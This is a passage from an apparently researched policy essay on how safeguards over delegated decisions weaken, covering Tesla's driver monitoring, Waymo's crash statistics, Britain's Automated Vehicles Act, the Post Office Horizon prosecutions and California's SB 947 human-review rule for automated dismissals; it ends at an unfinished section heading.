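Most automated driving systems that people can buy are driver assistance, which engineers call Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This safeguard works only if the human is paying attention. The law still treats that person as the driver, so a carmaker does not need any of California's driverless permits.

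Tesla introduced Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in 2015. A sensor measured the turning force on the steering wheel, and if it detected none for a while, the car displayed a warning, then beeped, and eventually slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The sensor could not detect whether the driver was looking at the road, and some owners hung weights on the wheel to fool it. After a fatal crash in California in 2018, federal investigators found that the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone. Tesla began using a camera inside the car to monitor drivers in 2021.

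The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update made warnings to drivers more prominent, added checks when Autopilot was used on roads it was not designed for, and suspended its use by drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

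In April 2024, NHTSA published its findings on 467 crashes. In 211 of them, a Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had crashed too. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could reverse it.

Tesla later relaxed some of the checks. In 2024 its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), stopped regularly prompting drivers to touch the wheel as long as the camera could see their eyes. This was a reasonable substitution, since gaze is better evidence of attention than a hand on the wheel. But in December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the latest version would let drivers send text messages in some traffic conditions, although nearly every state bans texting while driving. Tesla could make both changes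 by software update, without asking a regulator first. The driver's legal duty to supervise the car did not change, but the car did less to enforce it. Airlines can send pilots who are losing their manual skill to a simulator, but nobody requires car owners to do this.

### The federal crash-reporting order

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated system, including driver assistance, had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day. An amendment in June 2025 extended that deadline to five days. Companies also no longer had to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, or driverless crashes with very minor damage.

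Some of the lost reports were of little use. A car that scraped its underside while entering a car park used to count as a crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers. The institute examined 736 crashes on public roads and estimated that people would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Losing the towing reports matters more, because driver-assistance crashes are already hard to count.

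The federal crash-reporting order has had a larger gap since 2021. It requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody can calculate a company's crash rate unless the company volunteers its mileage. IIHS found that only Waymo did. California now requires every company with a permit to report mileage. It will also keep requiring crash reports in the federal format if NHTSA abandons the order, which the agency could do without a vote in Congress.

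### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo published its own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That amounts to about 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. The reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95%.

Waymo took its own crashes from the federal reports, regardless of who was at fault. For the human figure, it used police records from the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raised the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

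Waymo has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the crash data are public and the company has published its method in peer-reviewed journals. The institute's researchers also found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles up to 2024. They sorted the crash reports themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage.

The comparison has other limits. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough to support a conclusion about deaths alone. The comparison does not count a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything. It also leaves out freeways, so it could not resolve the DMV's concern about freeway construction zones.

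The record is good evidence for letting Waymo continue on city streets. But California created its driverless permits in 2018, and Waymo received the first one that year, long before anyone could have done this calculation. The permission made it possible to collect the evidence. Earned relaxation therefore explains the later expansion of the service better than it explains the original decision to do without a driver.

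### Who answers for a crash

When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket. Officers in the state can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, but the California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with it. A human driver would face a fine and could eventually lose their licence.

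Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility for a self-driving car before it reaches the road. The government must first authorise the vehicle as self-driving, and each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can fine that company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

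Under the Act, some cars must have a person ready to take over when prompted. This "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and must drive again once the time allowed for taking over has run out. On journeys that need no such person, as in a driverless taxi, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

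Under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim therefore does not have to work out which company was at fault.

The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold relevant safety information, and senior managers can be personally liable. A company that behaved as Cruise did in October 2023 could therefore face prosecution as well as the loss of its permits. Another offence covers marketing that could make people believe a car drives itself when it legally needs a driver.

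The safety principles under the Act must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a stricter comparison than Waymo's, which uses all drivers. It is also harder to make, because nobody records how many miles careful people drive. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

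## Computer evidence in English criminal courts

This case differs from the other eight because juries and magistrates in England still decide whether a defendant is guilty, and no law has passed that decision to a machine. But the courts came to accept a computer's record as proof of the fact on which the verdict depended, such as money missing from a shop. A defendant who cannot challenge the record may have little else to argue.

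### What section 69 required

Parliament attached a condition to such records in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Under the section, headed *Evidence from computer records* (1984), nobody could use a computer-produced document to prove a fact without showing that:

- there were no reasonable grounds to think that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate;
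- the computer had been working properly at all relevant times, or any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy.

Prosecutors could usually offer a certificate signed by someone responsible for the computer, though a court could insist on hearing a witness.

R v Shephard (1993) settled how much a witness had to know about a computer to vouch for its records. A store detective at Marks & Spencer had searched the till rolls and found no sale matching the goods in Shephard's possession. She said there had been no trouble with the central computer that served the tills, but she did not understand its technical workings. The House of Lords upheld the conviction. Lord Griffiths held that section 69 covered every computer document a party relied on, but he thought prosecutors would very rarely need an expert to satisfy it, because a witness familiar with what the computer did could give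 the evidence.

Later courts were similarly relaxed. LCCSA's *T v Ipswich Youth Court (1998)* (1998), a summary from an association of London criminal solicitors, describes an IT security manager as a good witness. The witness had to know what the computer was supposed to do and be able to say that it was doing so. In LCCSA's *R v Ana Marcolino (1999)* (1999), the Court of Appeal accepted that government licensing and external audit of a large company's records helped to show that nobody had misused its computer. A witness could give either kind of evidence without knowing about any fault in the software.

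### Repeal and the presumption of reliability

The Law Commission provisionally proposed in 1995 to repeal section 69 without replacing it, as Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69*, recounts. Its final report in 1997 gave four main reasons:

- Most computer errors were either obvious or came from people entering wrong data, which section 69 did not address.
- Computers had become so complex that certifying their operation was increasingly impractical.
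- Someone who relied on a document from another organisation's computer might have no means of showing that it had worked.
- The section was inconsistent, because it could exclude a printout but still let an expert use the same printout to form an opinion.

If a computer is too complex for its owner to certify, as the second reason holds, an outsider will find it even harder to prove that it failed. The first reason was a generalisation about computers, and the Commission had no measured error rates for the systems whose records would come before the courts. The repeal therefore gives little support to earned relaxation.

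Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 14 April 2000, according to the official text of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, Section 69* (1984). The ordinary common law then applied. Courts had long presumed that speedometers and traffic lights were working unless someone produced evidence that they were not. *Law relating to computer generated evidence* (2024), a set of slides from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, quotes this rule, which refers to "mechanical instruments".

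According to the official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* (1999), a court presumes that a computer system was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If there is such evidence, the party relying on the record must prove that the system worked. This rule partly substitutes for the safeguard in section 69, since a defendant can still make the prosecution prove reliability, but only after finding a reason to doubt it.

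A large accounting system is harder to test than a speedometer, which has one task and can be tested in a police garage. The system may handle a million transactions correctly and then get one wrong because a screen froze at the wrong moment.

### How a software fault looked like theft

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, across its branches in 1999. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should have by adding what the branch had received and subtracting what it had paid out. If staff counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them liable for shortfalls.

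In October 2015 a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland transferred £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze, the user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. According to the system, the smaller branch should have held £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu then found 112 cases of this fault over five years. Staff had corrected 108 of them at the time.

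Sub-postmasters could not start a new accounting period without declaring that their cash matched Horizon's figure. Many made a false declaration so they could keep trading while they looked for the mistake, and doing so exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft.

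The Post Office defended Horizon as robust, but even a very reliable system can produce misleading evidence if prosecutors look only at branches with shortfalls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15,000 branches balance their accounts every month and a fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, or 18 a year. If theft caused another 40 shortfalls a year, almost a third of all shortfalls would be false, even though the system got 99.99% of accounts right.

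### Why defendants could not rebut the record

Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that defendants can rebut the presumption only with evidence they are unlikely to have without access to the computer system. Sub-postmasters could print reports covering recent weeks. Fujitsu held the full transaction records and a log of known errors, and the Post Office had to pay for requests for the records beyond an annual allowance. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble.

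A defendant who asked for more records had to explain what fault they might reveal, which she could hardly do without seeing them. Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey accused of stealing about £74,000, asked repeatedly for more data before her trial in October 2010. Days before it began, a Post Office lawyer received a note about a Horizon fault that had affected about 60 branches, but nobody gave the note to the defence. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

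Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon data, according to Elkington (2024). The Post Office brought about 700 of these cases as a private prosecutor, so the supposed victim also investigated them and decided what to disclose.

### Bates, Hamilton and the 2024 Act

Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led a civil claim by 555 people against the Post Office. In Bates v Post Office (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions. He described the version in use until 2010 as "not remotely robust". Fujitsu staff could use remote access to change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log of known errors, and its lawyers questioned whether the log existed, but the claimants eventually obtained it.

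In the criminal appeals that followed, Hamilton v Post Office (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. The Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon but had not properly investigated them or told defendants about them. It had treated any shortfall Horizon showed as a real loss and left defendants to prove otherwise. The court upheld the other three convictions because they had not depended on Horizon's reliability.

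By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 convictions. A television drama that January caused public outrage, and in May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the rest without individual appeals. The Act left out people whom the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters and had still not finished reviewing their cases.

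Parliament helped one group with a well-publicised grievance but kept the general rule, so other defendants still face the presumption that the computer was working properly. Congress took the same approach with harassment claimants.

### Would section 69 have prevented the convictions?

Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the repeal made it unreasonably difficult to challenge a computer's record. Under section 69, someone would have had to state that Horizon was working properly at the defendant's branch, or that its faults had not mattered there. The defence could have asked that person about known errors, and the Post Office would have found it harder to claim that the error log was irrelevant. Some defendants who pleaded guilty might have received different advice if their lawyers had known that the prosecution had to prove this first.

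Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) compares the 900 or more convictions with about 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. This rise seems to support the argument, but the Post Office introduced Horizon at almost the same time as Parliament repealed section 69, so the figures do not separate the effect of a faulty system from the effect of a weaker rule.

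Other evidence suggests that section 69 would have stopped few of the prosecutions. For years after the repeal, Fujitsu employees kept copying the section's wording into their witness statements, declaring that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the records. The Post Office therefore often had the assurance that section 69 used to require. At Misra's trial it also called a Fujitsu engineer, whom the defence cross-examined, but the jury still did not hear about the fault described in the note.

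The section had also failed to protect people while it was in force. In a February 2026 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Lord Beamish described a postmistress in Northumberland who had just received a letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998. Patricia Owen, another sub-postmaster, was also tried in 1998, over losses recorded by Capture, an earlier Post Office program. An expert had written for her defence that Capture could produce "absurd gibberish", but he never gave evidence, and the jury convicted her.

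Disclosure was the more direct failure. A 1996 Act already required prosecutors to give the defence material that might undermine the prosecution case, and in Hamilton the Court of Appeal relied heavily on breaches of that duty. If the Post Office had disclosed the known errors, many defendants would have had the evidence to rebut the presumption.

Keeping section 69 as the courts applied it in 1999 would therefore probably have changed few outcomes. A stricter version, requiring the prosecution to produce the error log and explain why no known fault could account for the loss, might have prevented many convictions. The courts had weakened the section so much before Parliament repealed it that the repeal looked harmless. But the presumption probably made disclosure worse, because a prosecutor who need not prove that a system works has less reason to ask the supplier about faults.

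### Attempts at reform since 2025

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), on 21 January 2025. It accepted that the law had to reflect the modern world and, Mayer Brown reports, wanted an approach that would last as the use of AI grew. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) proposed in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that prosecutors should have to prove reliability, with three levels of scrutiny for different types of system.

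A year later the ministry had not changed the law, and members of the House of Lords tried to do so by amending the *Victims and Courts Bill*. Their amendment would have restored section 69 and required "a reasonable demonstration" that the relevant hardware and software were reliable. In the February debate, Baroness Kidron complained about ministers' repeated objection that change would slow prosecutions.

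In March, Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, put forward a more flexible version, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption but still let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This largely meets the objection about delay, since most computer evidence goes unchallenged, but it would have done less for sub-postmasters who pleaded guilty because they did not know there was anything to challenge.

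Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India. He said that criminal courts in those countries "have not ground to a halt". The Conservative spokesman, Lord Keen, also told the Lords that the need to remove the presumption was now clear. But the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 10 March 2026. Arbuthnot complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

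The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the body of judges and lawyers that writes those rules, took up the subject on 1 May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly, and that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the drafts as encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute. One of those conditions concerns whether people gave the computer accurate information, not whether the software processed it correctly.

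Procedural rules may not be able to remove the presumption, because it comes from the common law. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was also a matter for the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026)). *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, did not include the drafts on computer evidence. In September the ministry's page still listed its inquiry only as a closed call for evidence.

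The government has made more progress on disclosure. In July 2026 it accepted 45 recommendations from a review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher and promised a more intensive procedure for complex cases, according to the parliamentary tracking site Beyond the Vote (2026). But prosecutors can disclose only the records they have obtained, and a software supplier may be the only one with the list of known faults.

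## What the nine cases share and where they differ

Most of the nine delegations had several safeguards. The table follows one main safeguard for each, from the year the law attached it or a court first clearly stated it.

| Delegation | Main safeguard | Year | State in 2026 | How it weakened | Substitute or restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration in England | Either party could withdraw before the award | 1609 | Gone | Repeal in 1889 | Court rulings on points of law until 1979, then an appeal that parties can waive |
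| Arbitration in the United States | Exemption for workers' contracts | 1925 | Covers transport workers only | Narrow interpretation | Access to court restored for car dealers, harassment claimants and a few others |
| American agencies | Courts decide questions of law | 1946 | In force | Deference from 1984 | Restored by the Supreme Court in 2024 |
| Magistrate judges | Consent of the parties | 1968 for minor offences, 1979 for civil trials | Still needed for civil judgments and serious misdemeanours, but silence can count in civil cases | Narrow interpretation; repeal for petty offences | None for petty offences |
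| Credit scoring | Specific reasons for a refusal | 1976 | In force, but notices explain little | Hollowing | Stronger rights to see and correct credit files |
| Automated decisions in Europe | Ban on decisions by machine alone | 1978 in France, 1995 across the EU | Ban with exceptions in the EU; mainly for sensitive data in Britain | Partial repeal, through exceptions | Right to human intervention; wider reading by the EU's highest court in 2023 |
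| Aircraft autopilots | Pilots who supervise and can take over | By 1949 | Two pilots remain, with less practice at flying by hand | Hollowing | Simulator training |
| Driverless cars | A human driver in control | 1968 | Treaty wording intact, but an approved system can satisfy it | New treaty article in 2022 | Government permits, safety reports and remote staff |
| Computer evidence | Proof that the computer worked properly | 1984 | Gone | Narrow interpretation, then repeal in 1999 | Defendants can challenge a record if they find evidence of a fault |

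Only two of these safeguards have disappeared from the law altogether, so a search for repealed statutes would miss most of the change. The Supreme Court also removed two conditions on American agencies in a way that fits none of the five routes. It declared the legislative veto and the limit on dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission unconstitutional, and the agencies kept their powers. Congress cannot restore either condition by passing the same law again.

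### Pressures that recur

Competition for business affected the safeguards most clearly in England. In 1978 the Lord Chancellor told the House of Lords, according to Hansard, that his arbitration bill would remove legal obstacles to London's "full potential" as an international centre. Scotland had let parties contract out of a similar form of court review since 1972. Parliament repeated the bill's protection for small traders and consumers in the 1996 Act, but ministers never brought that protection into force. The government later asked for a review to ensure that the Act kept promoting Britain as a place to arbitrate, and the Law Commission's *Review of the Arbitration Act 1996* recommended repealing the unused provisions. Ministers made a similar economic argument for relaxing Britain's rule on automated decisions in 2025, but they were more concerned with productivity than with foreign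 competitors.

Pressure to save work and time weakened the safeguards on magistrate judges and computer evidence. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that a compromise rule can fail because it takes too much work to apply. The 1984 rule on computer evidence was a compromise between admitting every printout and requiring an expert each time. The Law Commission thought certifying complex systems was increasingly impractical, and ministers resisted restoring the rule partly because they feared delay. American judges also openly cited their workload when they allowed untenured magistrate judges to decide more cases with the parties' consent.

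One example of these costs is a 1970s contract dispute that Thomas (2016) recalls in *Developing commercial law through the courts*. It took seven days before an arbitrator and then 19 days of argument in three courts. One of the judges thought the whole dispute depended on the meaning of the word "condition".

Standard forms let organisations remove a safeguard from thousands of people without changing the law, as American employers have done with arbitration clauses. In England, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, parties often exclude appeals on points of law, sometimes through an institution's standard rules. Consent protects people better when someone asks for it after the dispute has begun, as American courts generally do before a magistrate judge takes over a civil case.

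Courts have also narrowed safeguards one small step at a time. Volokh explains in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* that legal rules are often vague at the margins, so courts can stretch a precedent beyond its original terms. The Supreme Court accepted a lawyer's spoken consent to a magistrate, and later accepted silence as consent in a civil case. English judges let a store detective vouch for a computer she did not understand. But judges can also read a safeguard broadly, as the EU's highest court did in a case about credit scores.

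In other cases the safeguard did not grow along with the delegation. American arbitration spread from merchants to employees and consumers, who had much less choice about the terms. The use of credit data spread from lending to insurance and renting, where companies do not have to give specific reasons for a refusal.

Finally, the people who are supposed to correct a delegate can lose the skill or information they need. Pilots who rarely fly by hand get worse at some parts of it. Thomas, then England's most senior judge, made a similar argument about commercial law. Disputes that began in arbitration used to give the courts a steady supply of legal questions, and he thought the restrictions of 1979 and 1981 had seriously reduced it. Parliament had wanted to attract business to London, but in his view it had weakened the body of law that helped to do so. Arbitration still produces about 30%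 of the Commercial Court's new claims, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, but applications to appeal on a point of law alone make up only about 8%. Without a comparable figure from before 1979, it is hard to say how far the supply has fallen.

### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan initially suspected managers of knowingly breaking safety rules, but the archives changed her mind, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for deciding whether to launch.

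Vaughan called the process she found the "normalization of deviance". Engineers saw evidence that the boosters were not performing as designed and reinterpreted it as acceptable. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), Vaughan considers the first such decision critical. In 1981 the engineers found unexpected O-ring damage, judged it acceptable and made a repair. The next flight had no damage, so they thought they had solved the problem. When damage returned, tests suggested that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed. Each decision relied on the earlier ones, and the engineers gradually accepted more damage. In a chapter of a NASA history (2006), Vaughan adds that the damage eventually became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

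Vaughan's concept of the normalisation of deviance is narrower than the loss of a safeguard. It applies when the standard stays the same but people come to see departures from it as normal, usually because nothing terrible has happened yet. The decline in pilots' manual flying fits fairly well. Heavy use of automation became normal while aircraft kept landing safely, and the regulator issued a warning only after flight data showed more errors. Drivers who look away from the road while a car steers itself may also come to see this as normal after enough uneventful trips, though Vaughan studied organisations, not individuals.

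The Post Office's treatment of Horizon only partly fits the pattern. The Post Office kept describing the system as robust despite known faults, but it also breached its legal duty to tell defendants about them. The examiners who falsified pilots' records also broke rules rather than reinterpreting them.

Most of the other losses do not resemble Challenger at all, because legislators, judges or regulators changed the rule openly and opponents objected at the time. The magistrate cases resemble it in one way, since each decision became a precedent for the next, but the dissenting judges described exactly what they thought the courts were giving up.

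Vaughan compares NASA with American air traffic control, which was also short of money and under pressure to keep to schedule but avoided a comparable series of disasters. Air traffic controllers belong to a union, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration gave them a legal right to take part in designing new technology. When controllers from two Boston-area facilities moved into one large room in 2004 and struggled to hear one another, managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room and reorganised the work. The comparison suggests that pressure alone does not erode safety. It cannot isolate the union's effect, because airliners are also a far more familiar technology than the shuttle was.

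### Which relaxations had evidence behind them

Aviation provides nearly all the examples of safeguards relaxed on the strength of a good record, notably automatic landing and two-person crews. California allowed driverless cars before Waymo had built up its safety record, and neither the Supreme Court's trust in arbitrators nor the Law Commission's trust in computers was based on measured performance.

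This is partly because aviation failures are easier to recognise. Everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, and investigators examine it. But a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and arbitrators often decide in private on questions that lawyers disagree about. Some delegates may therefore find it almost impossible to show that they have earned relaxed safeguards. That is a reason to be cautious about relaxing them, but it does not prove that these delegates perform badly.

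Regulators that measure performance have also tightened rules, as the FAA did for some older business jets and California did for Waymo's freeway trips. This supports the view that safeguards can loosen or tighten depending on a delegate's record.

Some substitute safeguards offered substantial protection. Parties to English arbitrations lost the right to withdraw, but for the next 90 years they could still take legal questions to court. Federal supervision of securities arbitration also protected many investors, but most employees had nothing similar.

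The weaker substitutes depend on someone who is unlikely to act, such as a rejected job applicant in Britain, a defendant who cannot inspect the computer, or a president whose own officials wrote the rule that Congress wants to cancel.

Neither rival explanation accounts for several of the largest losses. American employees and consumers lost access to court, petty offenders lost the right to insist on a tenured judge, and borrowers lost the effects test in federal lending rules. None of these changes followed a measured improvement in the delegate, and the substitutes were weak or absent. These losses are the best evidence for the claim that acceptance weakens safeguards. The evidence against it is that Congress repeatedly strengthened the right to correct credit files while scoring was spreading, and that Europe wrote exceptions into its ban before automated decisions had become familiar.

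### Why some safeguards lasted or came back

Organised groups have often defended safeguards successfully, and their task is easier when the people who want change carry the burden of proof. Car dealers persuaded Congress to restore their access to court, and airline pilots have so far kept two people in the cockpit. Californian truck drivers are organised too, but they failed to keep humans in heavy trucks. One difference is that the truckers needed a governor to sign a new law, while Europe's aviation regulator expects manufacturers to prove that fewer pilots would be safe.

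A regulator that can suspend permission can act without waiting for such a group or for a legislature. California used this power against Cruise and Waymo, and the FAA used a similar power over the business-jet exemptions. The power depends on accurate information, which Cruise at first did not fully provide. It is easier to use when the regulator can restrict only part of a service, because fewer passengers lose their transport.

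Courts can revive a safeguard if its wording is still in the statute, as they did with the 1946 instruction on questions of law and with Europe's rule on automated decisions. English judges could not do this for computer evidence because Parliament had deleted the text, so members of the Lords had to propose a new law.

Visible disasters also bring safeguards back, though often only for the people whose suffering drew attention. Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions but kept the presumption that computers work properly. Fatal air crashes have led to broader changes, including more simulator training in manual flying. Even broad reforms may miss the cause of a disaster. NASA made many safety changes after Challenger, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart after managers had come to treat damage from loose foam as routine. The official investigators concluded that NASA had not fixed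 the causes of the Challenger disaster.

### What nine cases cannot establish

Lawyers, journalists and scholars had already written about the nine cases, often because something had gone wrong, so the cases are not a random sample. Six come entirely from England or the United States, and the two on vehicles rely heavily on American records. That may make courts look especially important, because judges have so much influence over the law in both countries.

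*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how badly a selected sample can mislead. Scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments controlled or repressed organised labour, and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among a group of East Asian countries. But many slow-growing countries also repressed labour, and among developing countries more widely, differences in repression accounted for 7% of the variation and the relationship was slightly negative.

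It may be a mistake to blame high caseloads and standard forms for weakening safeguards. They appear in several cases where safeguards weakened, but they may be just as common where safeguards held. Nobody has counted the delegations whose conditions never changed, and these attract little attention because nothing happened. The nine cases include some safeguards that survived or grew stronger, which helps, but they can't replace a comparison group. A better study would list every delegation that a legislature approved in, say, one decade and follow all of them.

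The result also depends on what one counts as the safeguard. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that disputes about such bias often get stuck on how to define the outcome. Credit scoring looks like an improvement if the outcome is the right to correct a file, and a loss if it is the effects test. Classifying the changes also requires judgement. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complain that research on drift, layering and conversion has not produced clear empirical indicators. The new article in the road traffic treaty, for example, could reasonably count as layering, substitution or a partial repeal.

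The nine cases are also not independent of one another, so they provide less evidence than nine separate experiments would. The Supreme Court's main account of consent to magistrate judges came from a dispute about an agency, and France's ban on automated decisions inspired Europe's.

### Did acceptance cause the losses?

Legal acceptance caused every later weakening of the safeguards in a trivial sense, because nobody can weaken a condition on a delegation that does not exist. Under the stricter test in Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), a first decision must materially raise the probability that other people will later make a second one. His example is gun registration leading to confiscation. Registration might change people's attitudes to owning guns. It might also discourage ownership, leaving fewer voters to oppose confiscation, or make confiscation easier by giving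 the police a record of where the guns are.

Magistrate and bankruptcy judges provide the best evidence that legal acceptance causes safeguards to weaken, because the courts' dependence on these untenured judges became a reason to relax the limits on them. In American arbitration, attitudes seem to have mattered more than dependence. By 1989 the Supreme Court was dismissing its earlier caution as outdated hostility, and each decision that favoured arbitration made the next easier to justify. Employers who adopted arbitration clauses also gained a reason to defend them.

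In other cases, acceptance came first but other events explain the timing better. High interest rates made delay profitable in English arbitration in the 1970s. A new president ordered agencies to abandon the effects test, and leaving the EU allowed Britain to rewrite its rule on automated decisions. The safeguards also lasted for very different periods. English parties could withdraw from arbitration for 280 years after Vynior's Case, while Parliament repealed the rule on computer evidence after 15. If familiarity were the main cause, it would be hard to explain why the right to withdraw lasted so long.

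Dependence is a more convincing explanation than familiarity for why safeguards weaken, at least in the case of magistrate judges. A wider sample could test this explanation, which predicts that safeguards will weaken sooner where a delegate handles a large share of the work and the usual authority no longer has the staff to take it back.

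## How oversight of AI decisions could be made to last

Lawmakers have begun attaching conditions to AI decisions, and most of these rely on a human to check the AI's work. California, Colorado, the European Union and Utah have all adopted such a requirement since 2024.

### California's check on automated dismissals

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer in California cannot rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) requires an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system to direct a human to "corroborate" the decision. The employer cannot use the system's output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employee must receive a notice that a human reviewed the decision.

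The reviewer may use the same data that produced the output, so the check need not be independent. By that standard, a Post Office investigator could have corroborated a false shortfall with Horizon's own figures. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a stricter duty, to "conduct an independent investigation". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, promised "independent verification" in *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, but only "verification" in its announcement of the final vote, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*.

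Legislators also weakened the bill in other ways, according to the successive versions traced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). They removed workers' right to sue and made it optional rather than mandatory for the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law. They also deleted the word "deactivation", the usual term for blocking a driver from an app such as Uber's. According to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings and 90-day notice* (2026), McNerney had already dropped a requirement to warn workers before using such systems, because Newsom had objected to it when he vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

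The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than a careful review of a complicated case would cost, though the commissioner or a prosecutor can also ask a court for punitive damages. The burden of proof is more favourable to employees, because once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Even so, human review could easily become a formality. A manager could confirm dozens of dismissals from the same dashboard that recommended them, and the employer could truthfully state in every notice that a human had reviewed the decision.

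### Colorado and Europe change their rules before they apply

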